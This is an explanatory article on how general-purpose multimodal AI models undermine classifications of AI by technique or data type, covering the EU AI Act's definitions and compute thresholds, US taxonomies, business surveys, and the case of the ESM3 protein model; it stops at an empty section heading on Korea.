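# How general-purpose AI models break classifications of AI by technique

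## What it means to sort AI by technique, and what the sorting decides

Technique-based classification sorts artificial intelligence (AI) by how developers build it or by the kind of data it handles. Machine learning, rule-based AI and generative AI are labels for methods. Computer vision, speech recognition and natural language processing are labels for kinds of data (images, audio and text). Engineers call each kind of data a modality, and a model that handles several is multimodal. Governments, standards bodies and security agencies use both sets of labels to decide which software a law covers, which attacks to prepare for and which technical standards apply.

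The labels came into use for software that did one job. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can competently perform many distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A single multimodal model can fit nearly every category at once. This overlap is a nuisance in a textbook, but a much more serious problem for a regulator whose powers depend on the category.

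An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the product a person uses, made up of one or more models plus an interface, tools and other software. The spam filter in an email service is a system, and the model inside it is a large set of numbers that turns each message into a score. People use the two words interchangeably in conversation, but lawyers have to distinguish them. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024), who include European Commission researchers, devote part of their study of the EU AI Act's drafts to this distinction.

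### A rule with a consequence

A classification used in practice has three parts. Someone describes a system, a rule turns the description into a category, and a consequence follows from the category. The consequence might be which supervisor oversees the system, which threats to check for or which standards to meet. For the spam filter, the description is "learns from labelled emails to separate spam from ordinary mail", and the category is machine learning on text. One consequence is a list of known tricks against text classifiers to check for, such as misspelling words the filter has learned to associate with spam.

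A classification of AI can be as untidy as its users will tolerate, until money, duties or inspections depend on it. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for American legislators, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) treat definitions of AI as "operative legal tools rather than technical descriptions" and warn that changing a few words can alter which organisations a law covers.

In symbols, write c(s) for the category of a system s, and d(c) for the consequence of being in category c. Whoever applies the rule wants d(c(s)), and wants it to be one definite answer. Rules of this sort usually assume two things:

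- Each system has one category. Otherwise c(s) has several values, and the consequences may conflict.
- Every system has some category. Otherwise c(s) has no value and nothing follows at all.

Categories that satisfy both conditions form what mathematicians call a partition: they cut the whole field into pieces with no overlaps and no gaps.

The harm an overlap does depends on what the classification decides. A security team whose product appears on two threat lists can work through both, which takes some extra time. But if a rule is supposed to name one lead supervisor and the classification gives two, someone has to settle the dispute. A gap may go unnoticed, because a system that fits no category triggers no duty or inspection.

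### Why one category per system used to be enough

Both assumptions roughly held while developers trained one model for one task. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are mostly of this older sort, such as an email filter that learns from messages people have marked as spam or not spam, a diagnostic device that learns from medical images labelled by experts, and a fraud detector that learns from labelled transactions.

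In cases like these, the technique determined nearly everything else. The training data determined the modality, since a model trained only on scans can process only scans. The labels determined the task, which more or less determined the customer, and the customer's sector determined the regulator. "Medical image classifier" named a method, a kind of data and a use, so nobody had to decide which of the three the legal classification depended on. Adams and colleagues write in their timeline of AI definitions that AI systems used to be narrow in the information they could take in and put out. They compare the newer models to a general-purpose computer and the older systems to a calculator.

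Some systems have never fit a single label. A self-driving car, for example, combines vision, prediction and planning. Engineers could usually label each component of such a system separately and look up the consequences for each, but this works only if the system has separate components.

### The European list of techniques

The clearest attempt to write a technique-based classification into law came from the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Under Article 3(1) of the proposal, on which Hungary, Ireland and France commented in the Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), an AI system was "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques" in an annex, provided it could also generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*,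 had three groups:

1. Machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and deep learning among its methods.
2. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a program reasons from facts and rules that people have encoded. Expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement this way, are the familiar case.
3. Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating a probability as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods.

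Overlap between the techniques caused no problem here, because the law applied to any system that used "one or more" of them. To deal with gaps, the drafters proposed giving the Commission the power to amend the list as technology changed. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), a first compromise among the member states, kept that arrangement.

The list failed because it was too broad. Its third group, statistics, search and optimisation, describes a great deal of software that few people think of as AI, from route planners to the trend line in a spreadsheet. In July 2022, Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers to update definitions and uses* reported that several member states found the definition then under discussion "too broad and ambiguous" to separate AI from some conventional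 programs. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2022), the governments' agreed position, dropped the third group, deleted the annex and removed the Commission's power to update it.

The final Act went further. Its definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, names no technique. An AI system is a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". (The law still has an Annex I, but it is now a list of product-safety legislation.)

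Techniques did not disappear entirely, though. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable inference. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines have to define the limits of those two groups, with some odd results. Search and optimisation methods, which belonged to the deleted third group in 2021, are now examples in the logic-based group. Systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods fall outside the definition, even if they use machine learning. The Commission names linear and logistic regression among those established methods, and treats long use as one sign that a system does no more than "basic data processing". It also excludes simple predictors because of their performance, although it concedes that they may technically count as machine learning.

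So whether a system counts as AI was first a question of method, but it now depends partly on how old the method is and how well it performs. Logistic regression is a standard way to compute a credit score, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether a bank's plain regression scorecard counts as AI under the Act. It almost certainly would have under the 2021 list.

### What the technique decided, and what the use decided

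Even in the 2021 proposal, the technique settled only whether the law applied. The duties depended on two other lists, one of laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, and one of sensitive uses such as hiring, exam marking and judging a person's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal, financial supervisors would oversee AI at regulated credit institutions, and the bodies that already assessed medical devices would check the AI in them against the new requirements as part of the existing procedure. Harmonised standards would supply the technical detail. These are European technical standards, and once the EU has cited one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply.

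All of this depends on intended purpose, which is the use a provider states for its system in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Intended purpose differs from the system's objective, which is what the software optimises. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a company's virtual assistant, whose objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with particular tasks. The same software with the same objective could have another intended purpose in another firm. As early as November 2021, a clause before the Council of the European Union would have treated general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, leaving them outside the Act's requirements.

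The law used technique to decide which systems it covered and intended purpose to assign their duties. This split matters when technique and purpose lead to different classifications, but it hardly mattered for a tool that did one thing, because both led to the same one.

An amendment of July 2026, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, brought technique back into the Act as a way of deciding which organisations may test a system. Some high-risk systems need approval from an independent testing organisation, called a conformity assessment body, and each body may assess only the types of AI for which a national authority has designated it. The amendment lists codes for describing those types. "AIP" codes identify AI covered by particular product laws. "AIB" codes identify biometric systems, which recognise or categorise people from bodily data such as faces. "AIH" codes identify the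 underlying type of AI technology, whatever the product.

The codes also work differently from the 2021 list. An AIH code can apply together with a product code or a biometric code, and the legislators call the result a "multi-dimensional typology". At least for this purpose, they no longer put each system in a single category but describe it by several properties.

### The American vocabulary

The Congressional Research Service, which prepares background research for members of the US Congress, has a taxonomy that shows how untidy the ordinary terms are before any law touches them. Harris, Wells and Madrid (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Taxonomy*, drew it up because legislators kept asking which AI terms to define and how they relate. Each term has a sensible definition. The trouble is that the definitions rest on different things:

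| Term | What puts something in the category |
|---|---|
| Expert systems | Programmers encoded the rules; it does not learn |
| Machine learning | It identifies patterns in data |
| Deep learning | It uses neural networks, usually with many layers |
| Natural language processing | It handles written or spoken language |
| Robotics | It is a physical machine that replicates or assists human actions |
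| Generative AI | It produces text, images, audio or code |
| General-purpose models | It learned from large amounts of diverse data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks |

A translation chatbot meets at least four of these descriptions. Harris and colleagues describe language applications as "spanning multiple AI terms and approaches", and caution that experts have not agreed on firm boundaries or a hierarchy among the terms. They also report a debate over whether expert systems, which do not learn, should still count as AI. The European Commission, however, uses early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI.

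The taxonomy has no legal effect, so its overlaps cause no problems until a drafter copies a term into a statute. Congress had already had some experience of this with its 2018 defence authorisation act, which defined AI in five alternative ways, from systems that learn from data to "a set of techniques, including machine learning". According to the entry on that act in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, most current AI systems meet several of the five definitions, which may leave people unsure which one governs a borderline case. This was tolerable for the Defense Department, which wanted a broad definition for budgets and coordination. Two years later Congress wrote a new definition for a government-wide AI programme and left the techniques out, much as the EU would do in its final Act.

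### One model under four products

Suppose a company has trained one general-purpose model that accepts text, images and audio and answers in writing or speech. Four products run on it.

The first is a bank's system that reads a loan application and the applicant's account history, then gives the loan officer a credit score and a few lines of explanation. The second is a hospital tool that reads X-rays and CT scans and drafts a report, which a radiologist corrects and signs. The third is a parcel company's telephone agent, which talks with customers and can look up a parcel or move a delivery to another day. The last is a general chat assistant that the model's own developer offers to the public on the web and as a phone app. People can use text, photos or speech to ask it about anything.

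Each product has its own interface, instructions and connections to other software. The model underneath is the same in all four.

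## Why one multimodal model fits every category

The developer of a medical image classifier chooses its data and task before training, and those choices determine which categories it fits. The developer of the model behind the four products instead converted text, images and sound into a common form, trained a single network on all of it and let others choose the task.

### One network for text, images and sound

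Neural networks compute with numbers, so software must first convert data into them. It splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. In a common design for images, the software cuts a picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers of the same length. A 224 × 224 pixel picture cut into 16 × 16 pixel squares becomes 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The software splits sound into a sequence of short time slices.

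The network then receives one long sequence, such as an X-ray followed by a typed request to describe it, and processes all of it with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Engineers have other ways to combine kinds of data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards deployment-centric multimodal AI beyond vision and language*, distinguish early fusion, which combines the raw features, from late fusion, which combines the outputs of a separate process for each kind. Many telephone agents have been chains of components in which one model transcribes the caller, a second program picks a reply and a third reads it aloud. An engineer can label one component of such a chain speech recognition, but a single network has no separate component that fits the label.

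The training method matters as much as the data format. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain that developers of task-specific systems almost always use supervised learning, in which they collect inputs paired with correct answers. General-purpose models start with self-supervision, in which the data supply their own answers. The developer hides part of the data, and the network learns to fill it in. Models behind chat assistants usually learn to predict the next token. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training adjusts the weights to make this sum as large as possible:

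log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Here p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability the network gave to the actual third token after seeing the first two.

The formula doesn't specify a task or a kind of data, but a network must learn many tasks to predict well. If a photograph comes before its caption in the training data, predicting the caption amounts to describing the photograph. In the same way, the model learns speech recognition from recordings followed by their transcripts, and translation from sentences followed by their French versions. Developers then train the model further, for example on people's ratings of answers. Wang and colleagues argue that even after this training, the model relies on a general internal representation that serves many tasks.

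### Choosing the task afterwards

A company can give such a model its task in several ways. The simplest is a prompt, an instruction that enters the model as more tokens. The bank's prompt might ask for a credit score and a short explanation. The hospital might prefer fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as past X-rays with the reports radiologists wrote. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but Wang and colleagues point out that the company does not need to know how the developer built the original model, and the developer does not need to know what the company wants. The parcel company connects its model to tools. The model writes a request to look up a parcel, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as tokens.

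The builder of a task-specific system usually has to train a new model for a new task, whereas an employee can change a general-purpose model's task in an afternoon by editing a paragraph of instructions. Classification by technique fails for general-purpose models in three ways, which are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

### One model earns several labels

The model under the four products counts as machine learning, deep learning, generative AI, natural language processing, computer vision and speech recognition, so c(s) has at least six values. Some of this overlap is harmless because deep learning is a branch of machine learning, and a drafter who finds both labels on one system can use the narrower one. But neither computer vision nor speech recognition contains the other, so there is no obvious way to choose between them when a rule requires a single category.

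*Proposed Supplement Questions*, a 2023 draft for a US business survey, let firms tick any of eighteen kinds of AI. A firm with one ordinary chatbot could have ticked natural language processing, machine learning, neural networks, deep learning, chatbots and large language models. Ticking six boxes for one product causes little trouble in a survey that allows multiple answers, but anyone who added up the ticks would badly overcount the products.

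Overlap is also ordinary in daily use, according to *From Images to Tasks* (Ye, Counts and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people do with the images they upload to chat assistants. The study took a random sample of consumer conversations with Microsoft Copilot from August and September 2024 and kept the 42,617 in which the user had uploaded at least one image. To protect privacy, it used short summaries of the conversations written by a language model, gpt-4o-mini. The same model drew up ten categories, including recognising objects, extracting text, reasoning, writing code and analysing data. It started from categories in earlier research and revised them in batches, using 10,000 of the conversations. It then gave each conversation a main category and, where one applied, a second.

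The model assigned two categories to about 74% of the conversations. The most common combination, knowledge plus writing, covered 8.4% of conversations, and recognition plus reasoning covered 8.1%. Two people labelled 200 conversations by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs about as well as the two people's labels matched each other's.

The 74% is a rough estimate. The instructions encouraged the model to look for a second category, which probably raised the share, while the limit of two hid any conversation that needed three. Some categories, especially "knowledge", are loose enough to fit almost anything. The study is therefore better evidence that overlap is normal than of how much there is. Gaps were rare. When Ye and colleagues applied the ten categories to 23,413 ChatGPT conversations containing images, only 62 fitted none of them.

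Overlap causes problems for anyone who tests a model one label at a time. Ye and colleagues sorted 866 tasks from published benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) into the same categories. Tasks that combine recognition with reasoning were about three times as common in the benchmarks as in real conversations. Writing code from an image made up 3.9% of conversations, but only three of the 866 tasks tested it.

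### The label changes while the model stays the same

If the bank lets loan applicants photograph their payslips instead of typing in their income, its credit product now does computer vision, although the model's weights haven't changed. Similarly, the parcel company's agent stops being a speech recognition product if the company moves it from the telephone to text chat.

The spam filter's category, c(s), depended on the system alone, so an inspector could have worked it out from how the developer trained the filter. For a product built on a general-purpose model, the category depends on both the model m and the use u, so the rule must be c(m, u). Two products can share m and fall into different categories, so an inspector who examines only the model cannot tell which category applies. A category assigned at launch can also be wrong a month later.

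Screenshots show that the label "computer vision" may have little to do with the user's task. Ye and colleagues found that people often upload pictures of code, spreadsheets and other formatted text, apparently to save retyping. The file is an image, the content is text, and the user may want a working program back. For the study, two people judged whether the users in 200 conversations could reasonably have done their tasks with text alone, and decided that only 30% of the conversations needed the image. Whether the rest counted as computer vision depended mostly on whether the user had found it easier to paste a picture.

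### Every model earns the same labels

A rule could cope with both problems so far by allowing several labels and updating them as uses change. It would still fail if every model ended up with the same set. Information theory gives a way to measure this. Suppose a share p of the systems in some population carries a label. The average information in learning whether a randomly chosen system has it, in bits, is

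H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A yes/no label provides the most information, H = 1 bit, when half of all systems have it (p = ½), and none, H = 0, when every system has it (p = 1).

Suppose a register lists 100 systems, half of which process images and half text. The label "processes images" then gives one bit of information about a system. If the owners replace 90 of the systems, drawn equally from both halves, with products built on a multimodal model, and the registrar labels each product by what its model can do, all 90 get the label. Five of the ten old systems also have it, so it applies to 95% of the register and gives about 0.29 bits. Once the last ten are replaced in the same way, every system has the label and it gives no information.

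The number also limits how useful a classification is to a regulator, because the consequence d(c) can carry no more information about the system than the category does. At zero bits, every system gets the same consequence. A duty attached to "processes images" would then apply to every system on the register, just as a duty on "all AI" would.

A high score does not make a label useful, of course. Labels assigned by coin toss would carry a full bit each.

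Comparing the four products shows which columns of the table are still informative. The second column covers what the model can do, and the others cover what each product does.

| Label | Model underneath | Bank's credit scorer | Hospital X-ray tool | Parcel telephone agent | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
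| Natural language processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Computer vision | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speech recognition | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive AI | Yes | Yes | Arguable | No | Depends on the question |

The second column hardly varies among multimodal models of this kind, so the labels cannot distinguish one model from another. The top three labels don't help distinguish the four products either. However, computer vision and speech recognition each apply to two of the four products, and together they give each product a different pair of answers, which provides the two bits of information needed to tell four products apart.

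This helps less than it seems to. The two labels separate the products only because the companies connected different inputs, and after the payslip change, the bank's product would have the same answers as the hospital tool on both. Products with the same answers can also carry different risks. A phone app that identifies mushrooms from photographs and writes a paragraph about them would have the same first five answers as the hospital tool.

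The credit scorer in the bottom row also counts as both predictive and generative AI, because it predicts whether someone will repay and generates an explanation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses those two categories to organise its catalogue of attacks.

### What surveys by technology type count

National statistics offices still count business use of AI by type. Luxembourg's office, STATEC, collects its data for EU-wide statistics, and its questionnaire, STATEC's *Survey on the usage of information and communication technologies by enterprises* (2025), has a separate yes/no box for each of eight technologies:

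- analysing written language
- speech recognition
- generating text, speech or program code
- generating pictures, video or audio
- recognising objects or people in images
- machine learning for data analysis
- automating workflows or assisting decisions
- machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones

The first five categories are defined by the kind of data, the sixth by method, the seventh by function and the last by whether the system has a body. A firm whose staff use one multimodal assistant could truthfully tick the first five, and perhaps the next two.

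*Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that 19.95% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Of all such enterprises, 11.8% used it to analyse written language, 9.5% to generate pictures, video or audio, 8.8% to generate language or code, and 7.2% for speech recognition. These shares add up to 37.3%, so the average firm that used AI used it for almost two of these four purposes.

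The boxes are still informative, though. Among firms that use AI, about 59% ticked written-language analysis and 36% ticked speech recognition. By the formula above, each of the four boxes provides more than 0.9 bits. If most of these firms had a multimodal assistant and ticked everything it could do, the shares would be near 100%.

One explanation is that many firms still have only narrow tools. Another is that firms tick what they do with a general tool and ignore what else it could do, in which case the survey counts uses under the names of technologies. The figures can't show which explanation accounts for more, because the question does not cover which product or model each tick refers to. Respondents may not think in terms of techniques at all. After a pilot, the UK government's *AI cyber security survey* added examples to its list of AI technologies to help businesses recognise tools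 they might already be using.

The growth fits the spread of chat assistants. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) reported that the largest increases from 2024 to 2025 were in analysing written language, up 4.9 percentage points, and generating language, up 3.4. The 2025 levels are probably out of date, because Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) put the share of Finnish enterprises using AI 17 points higher than a year before.

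### The reply from narrow systems

This problem may not matter to someone who runs a factory. A model that predicts bearing failures from vibration data does one job with one kind of data. "Machine learning on sensor readings" describes it well, and an engineer can infer from that description, for example, what faulty inputs would look like and how to measure the model's errors.

Systems like this are still widespread. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* covers disease diagnostics, predictive maintenance, automated transport and precision farming. STATEC's examples of AI in production include tools that find product defects and software that predicts when machines need maintenance. General-purpose models also do not fit every category. Liu and colleagues counted 2024 preprints on multimodal AI by the pair of data types they combined,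 and found vision or language in 88.9% of the pairs. They argue that researchers have neglected tables and time series, which much industrial prediction relies on.

In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Colajanni (2026) runs regressions on European data and finds that image recognition and process automation are the types of AI most strongly associated with higher labour productivity. If narrow systems do much of the valuable work, that is an economic reason to keep a classification that suits them. But the association may arise because productive firms are quicker to adopt AI. Image recognition also doesn't require a narrow system, since a firm can photograph parts and ask a general-purpose model to spot the cracks.

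Surveys of firms cannot show how common narrow systems are either. In Ireland, the Central Statistics Office's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 7.8% of enterprises used AI for administration in 2025, 3.3% for production and 1.5% for logistics. The low production figure doesn't mean that narrow systems are rare, because the survey counts firms rather than systems. A manufacturer with 200 predictive models counts once, the same as a shop with one chat subscription.

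The reply is right about the systems it describes, and nobody needs to reclassify the bearing model. But you cannot tell from a technique label whether a system is one of them. The bank's plain regression scorecard and its new product built on a general-purpose model are both "machine learning for credit scoring", yet only the second can be given a different task with a new prompt. Wang and colleagues, who argue that generality makes these models a poor target for regulation, still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after a company has fine-tuned it for prediction. An inspector cannot go by the training method either, because some developers use self-supervision for single-purpose systems, and BERT, a well-known language model trained that way, does not write fluent new text. To find out which kind of system the bank has, someone has to ask what model it is built on.

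## Laws that make general-purpose AI a category of its own

The bank's regression scorecard and its new credit product are both machine learning, so a supervisor has to ask about the underlying model to tell them apart. EU lawmakers addressed this in the AI Act by creating a second legal category, the general-purpose AI model, alongside the AI system. Officials often respond this way, keeping the old categories and adding a new one, and the AI Act is the best-known example.

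### Why the EU began to regulate models

The 2021 proposal regulated only systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, describe two assumptions that the launch upset. One was that each system has a specific purpose. The other was that firms would develop and sell whole systems, whereas any company could now build a product on OpenAI's model. (They wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project but have no responsibility for its contents.)

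Meyers and colleagues point out that lawmakers could have kept the old structure. People can't use a model until someone gives it an interface, so the duties could have stayed with the companies that supply systems. Lawmakers could have given a product with several uses a different legal class for each use.

One reason this did not happen was a dispute over blame. System suppliers argued that they couldn't answer for risks in somebody else's model, and model developers replied that the risks became real only in systems they had not built. Lawmakers did not want a law that let each side blame the other. Some also held that some risks come from the model whatever its use. Subjecting one model to different and possibly conflicting duties, depending on each customer's purpose, would also have undermined the legal certainty the Act was meant to provide.

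### The definition and the test

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model mostly by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and be able to be built into a variety of other products. The definition applies however the developer puts the model on the market, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data but does not require it.

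Recital 97 of the AI Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it. Under Recital 98, a model should count as general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (its weights) and was trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

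None of this tells a developer how many tasks make a wide range. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials concluded that a precise list of tasks was not feasible and that the many companies affected needed something simple to check. They settled on an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- the developer used more than 10²³ FLOP to train the model, and
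- the model can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

FLOP here means floating-point operations, the individual sums a computer does during training, and the total is called training compute. It is roughly proportional to the number of parameters N multiplied by the number of training examples D:

C ∝ N × D

One threshold on training compute, C, therefore replaces separate thresholds for the size of the model and the size of its training data. According to the Commission, 10²³ FLOP is typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data, the kind of model Recital 98 describes. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation. Some of its earlier reference models had used less compute, but academic groups and non-profits had trained those purely for research, and the Commission decided they did not represent the models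 the Act should cover.

The Commission allows exceptions to the criterion. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it can do only a few things, and one that falls short of it still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of things.

The guidelines rely heavily on these exceptions. Of their nine examples of models outside the category, six meet the criterion by the Commission's own account, including models that only transcribe speech, sharpen images or write songs from lyrics. To exclude them, someone must judge how many tasks each can competently perform, which is the judgement the criterion was supposed to make easier. The Commission also applies its wording loosely. It treats the image sharpener as meeting the criterion because it "can generate images", although the criterion refers to generating images from text.

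Both parts of the criterion are technique-based. The first, compute, describes how the developer built the model, and the second lists modalities. Although the legislators removed techniques from the definition of an AI system, the Commission now uses them to recognise a general-purpose model. Meyers and colleagues call this a break with technological neutrality, the principle that a law should treat equivalent technologies alike and survive technical change. They are right about the guidelines, but companies have no agreed way to measure generality, while even a small one can estimate its training compute in an afternoon. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and says it may take benchmarks into account later, and its Joint Research Centre has been working on a test of capabilities.

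### Who gets the duties

The model underlying the four products answers in writing or speech, so it meets the second part of the criterion, and any commercial model of that kind is very likely to meet the first. Its developer therefore has the duties that the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists for all general-purpose models: to document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

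The bank, the hospital and the parcel company don't take on these duties by writing a prompt or connecting tools. Fine-tuning can make a company the provider of a modified model, but only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the hospital would have to use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune it on X-ray reports, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

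The Act itself sets a second threshold a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning possible serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The developer of such a model must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all these duties with fines.

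This upper level has no list of modalities. But only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk in the Act's sense, so a model that fails the language part of the lower test may never reach the upper level.

### A protein model outside the category

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024) presents ESM3, a model that generates proteins. Hayes, Rao and colleagues represented each protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. They converted all three into tokens, hid some of the tokens and trained a single network to fill them in. Multimodal chat models apply the same method to other kinds of data.

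A user can supply any part of a protein's description and ask the model for the rest. In their best-known experiment, the developers gave the model a few structural details from a natural fluorescent protein and asked for new fluorescent proteins. They made and tested 96 of its suggestions, found a dim protein unlike any in nature and had the model continue from there. According to *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of the model, a second batch of 96 included a protein about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins, although only 58% of its sequence matched the closest known one.

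The largest version has 98 billion parameters and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than ten times the Commission's threshold. It is less clear whether the model generates language. Its developers call it a language model, and a protein sequence can be written as a string of letters. But the Commission chose language because a model that generates it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." This reasoning applies only to human language. The guidelines also exclude a model built specifically for "physical systems" from the category if it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

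Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 falls outside the guidelines' test and that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it. They think the Act should, partly because they fear such models could help people make biological weapons.

Their paper contains an error that matters to the argument. They give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the compute of the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest. Since compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the smallest version would have needed about

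1.07 × 10²⁴ × (1.4 / 98) ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

even if the developers had trained it on as much data as the largest, and they used less. The two versions therefore get different results:

| Test | Largest ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | Downloadable ESM3 (1.4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| At least a billion parameters (Recital 98) | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10²³ FLOP (guidelines) | Yes | No |
| Generates language, or images or video from text (guidelines) | No | No |
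| More than 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | No | No |

The case for including ESM3 rests on Recital 98 and the model's range of abilities. Qureshi and colleagues list generating new sequences, predicting structures, finding sequences that fit a given structure, labelling functions and designing proteins step by step. They also note that Annex XIII, the Act's criteria for designating models with systemic risk, includes biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had models like this in mind. But all these tasks concern proteins, and the Act does not define "significant generality", so it is uncertain whether versatility within one field is enough. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide the question.

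Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

1. The Commission could read Article 3(63) more broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose and designate it as having systemic risk.
2. It could revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement, adding an exemption to it, or counting models that do many distinct tasks within one field.
3. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a model with systemic risk whether or not it is general-purpose.
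4. The EU could use other laws, for example by adding biological models to its list of exports with both civilian and military uses.

They regard the first as the easiest quick fix and would prefer to combine it with the second. The downloadable version worries them most, but its compute is too low for a revised language requirement alone to bring it in. Dropping the requirement would also leave compute as the only test. The chess model and the weather model that the Commission gives as examples, each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, would then meet it, and officials would have to use their judgement to exclude them.

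The third remedy, amending the Act, deals with the problem more directly. Most people would not call a protein model general-purpose, and the Commission's reading of the phrase is reasonable. The problem is that the Act uses generality to decide which models face duties about severe risk, though a specialised model can be dangerous too. Amendment would be slow, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge, but officials would not have to stretch the word "general" to cover models that worry them for other reasons.

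### What other governments put in their definitions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the idea of a separate category has spread. The twenty include the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The study excludes the United States and China because it covers only jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models.

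Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms for each jurisdiction. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised sub-class such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such models. An AI model helped extract the provisions, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, the researchers recorded the absence as a finding.

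Of the 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and drafts that qualified, 42 contained a definition. Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one, and fifteen of those base their definitions on a written description, the kind of content the model produces, or both. Only the EU and Korea also use a capability trigger, such as a compute threshold, and let an authority designate a model.

Of the 52 definitions that Schwab and colleagues found, just over two thirds do not refer to the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Eighteen match none of the six features that the researchers associate with general-purpose AI, because they define generative AI purely by its output. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan have only definitions of this kind.

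Defining the category by output brings back the problem from the previous section, because all four products in the running example are generative. The label also depends on a detail of the product. If the bank kept the score but removed the written explanation, its product would arguably no longer be generative AI, even though the model and the decision about the applicant would be the same.

Schwab and colleagues are also troubled that only five of the twenty binding laws in their collection define the category, while nearly half of the non-binding documents do. Some of the other fifteen laws may not need a definition, though, because a law against a particular harmful use can apply to anyone who engages in it, whatever model they used. The researchers found that prohibitions target uses nearly four times as often as capabilities. A missing definition matters more when a law gives duties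 to model developers, because they have to know whether it covers them.

The researchers acknowledge limits to their study. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions do not describe the world as a whole. They took their six features partly from the EU's Act, so it means little that only the EU's definitions cover all six. Including documents that define only generative AI could have exaggerated the focus on outputs, but the main pattern held when the researchers removed the twelve documents that qualified solely on that basis.

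### Korea's higher threshold

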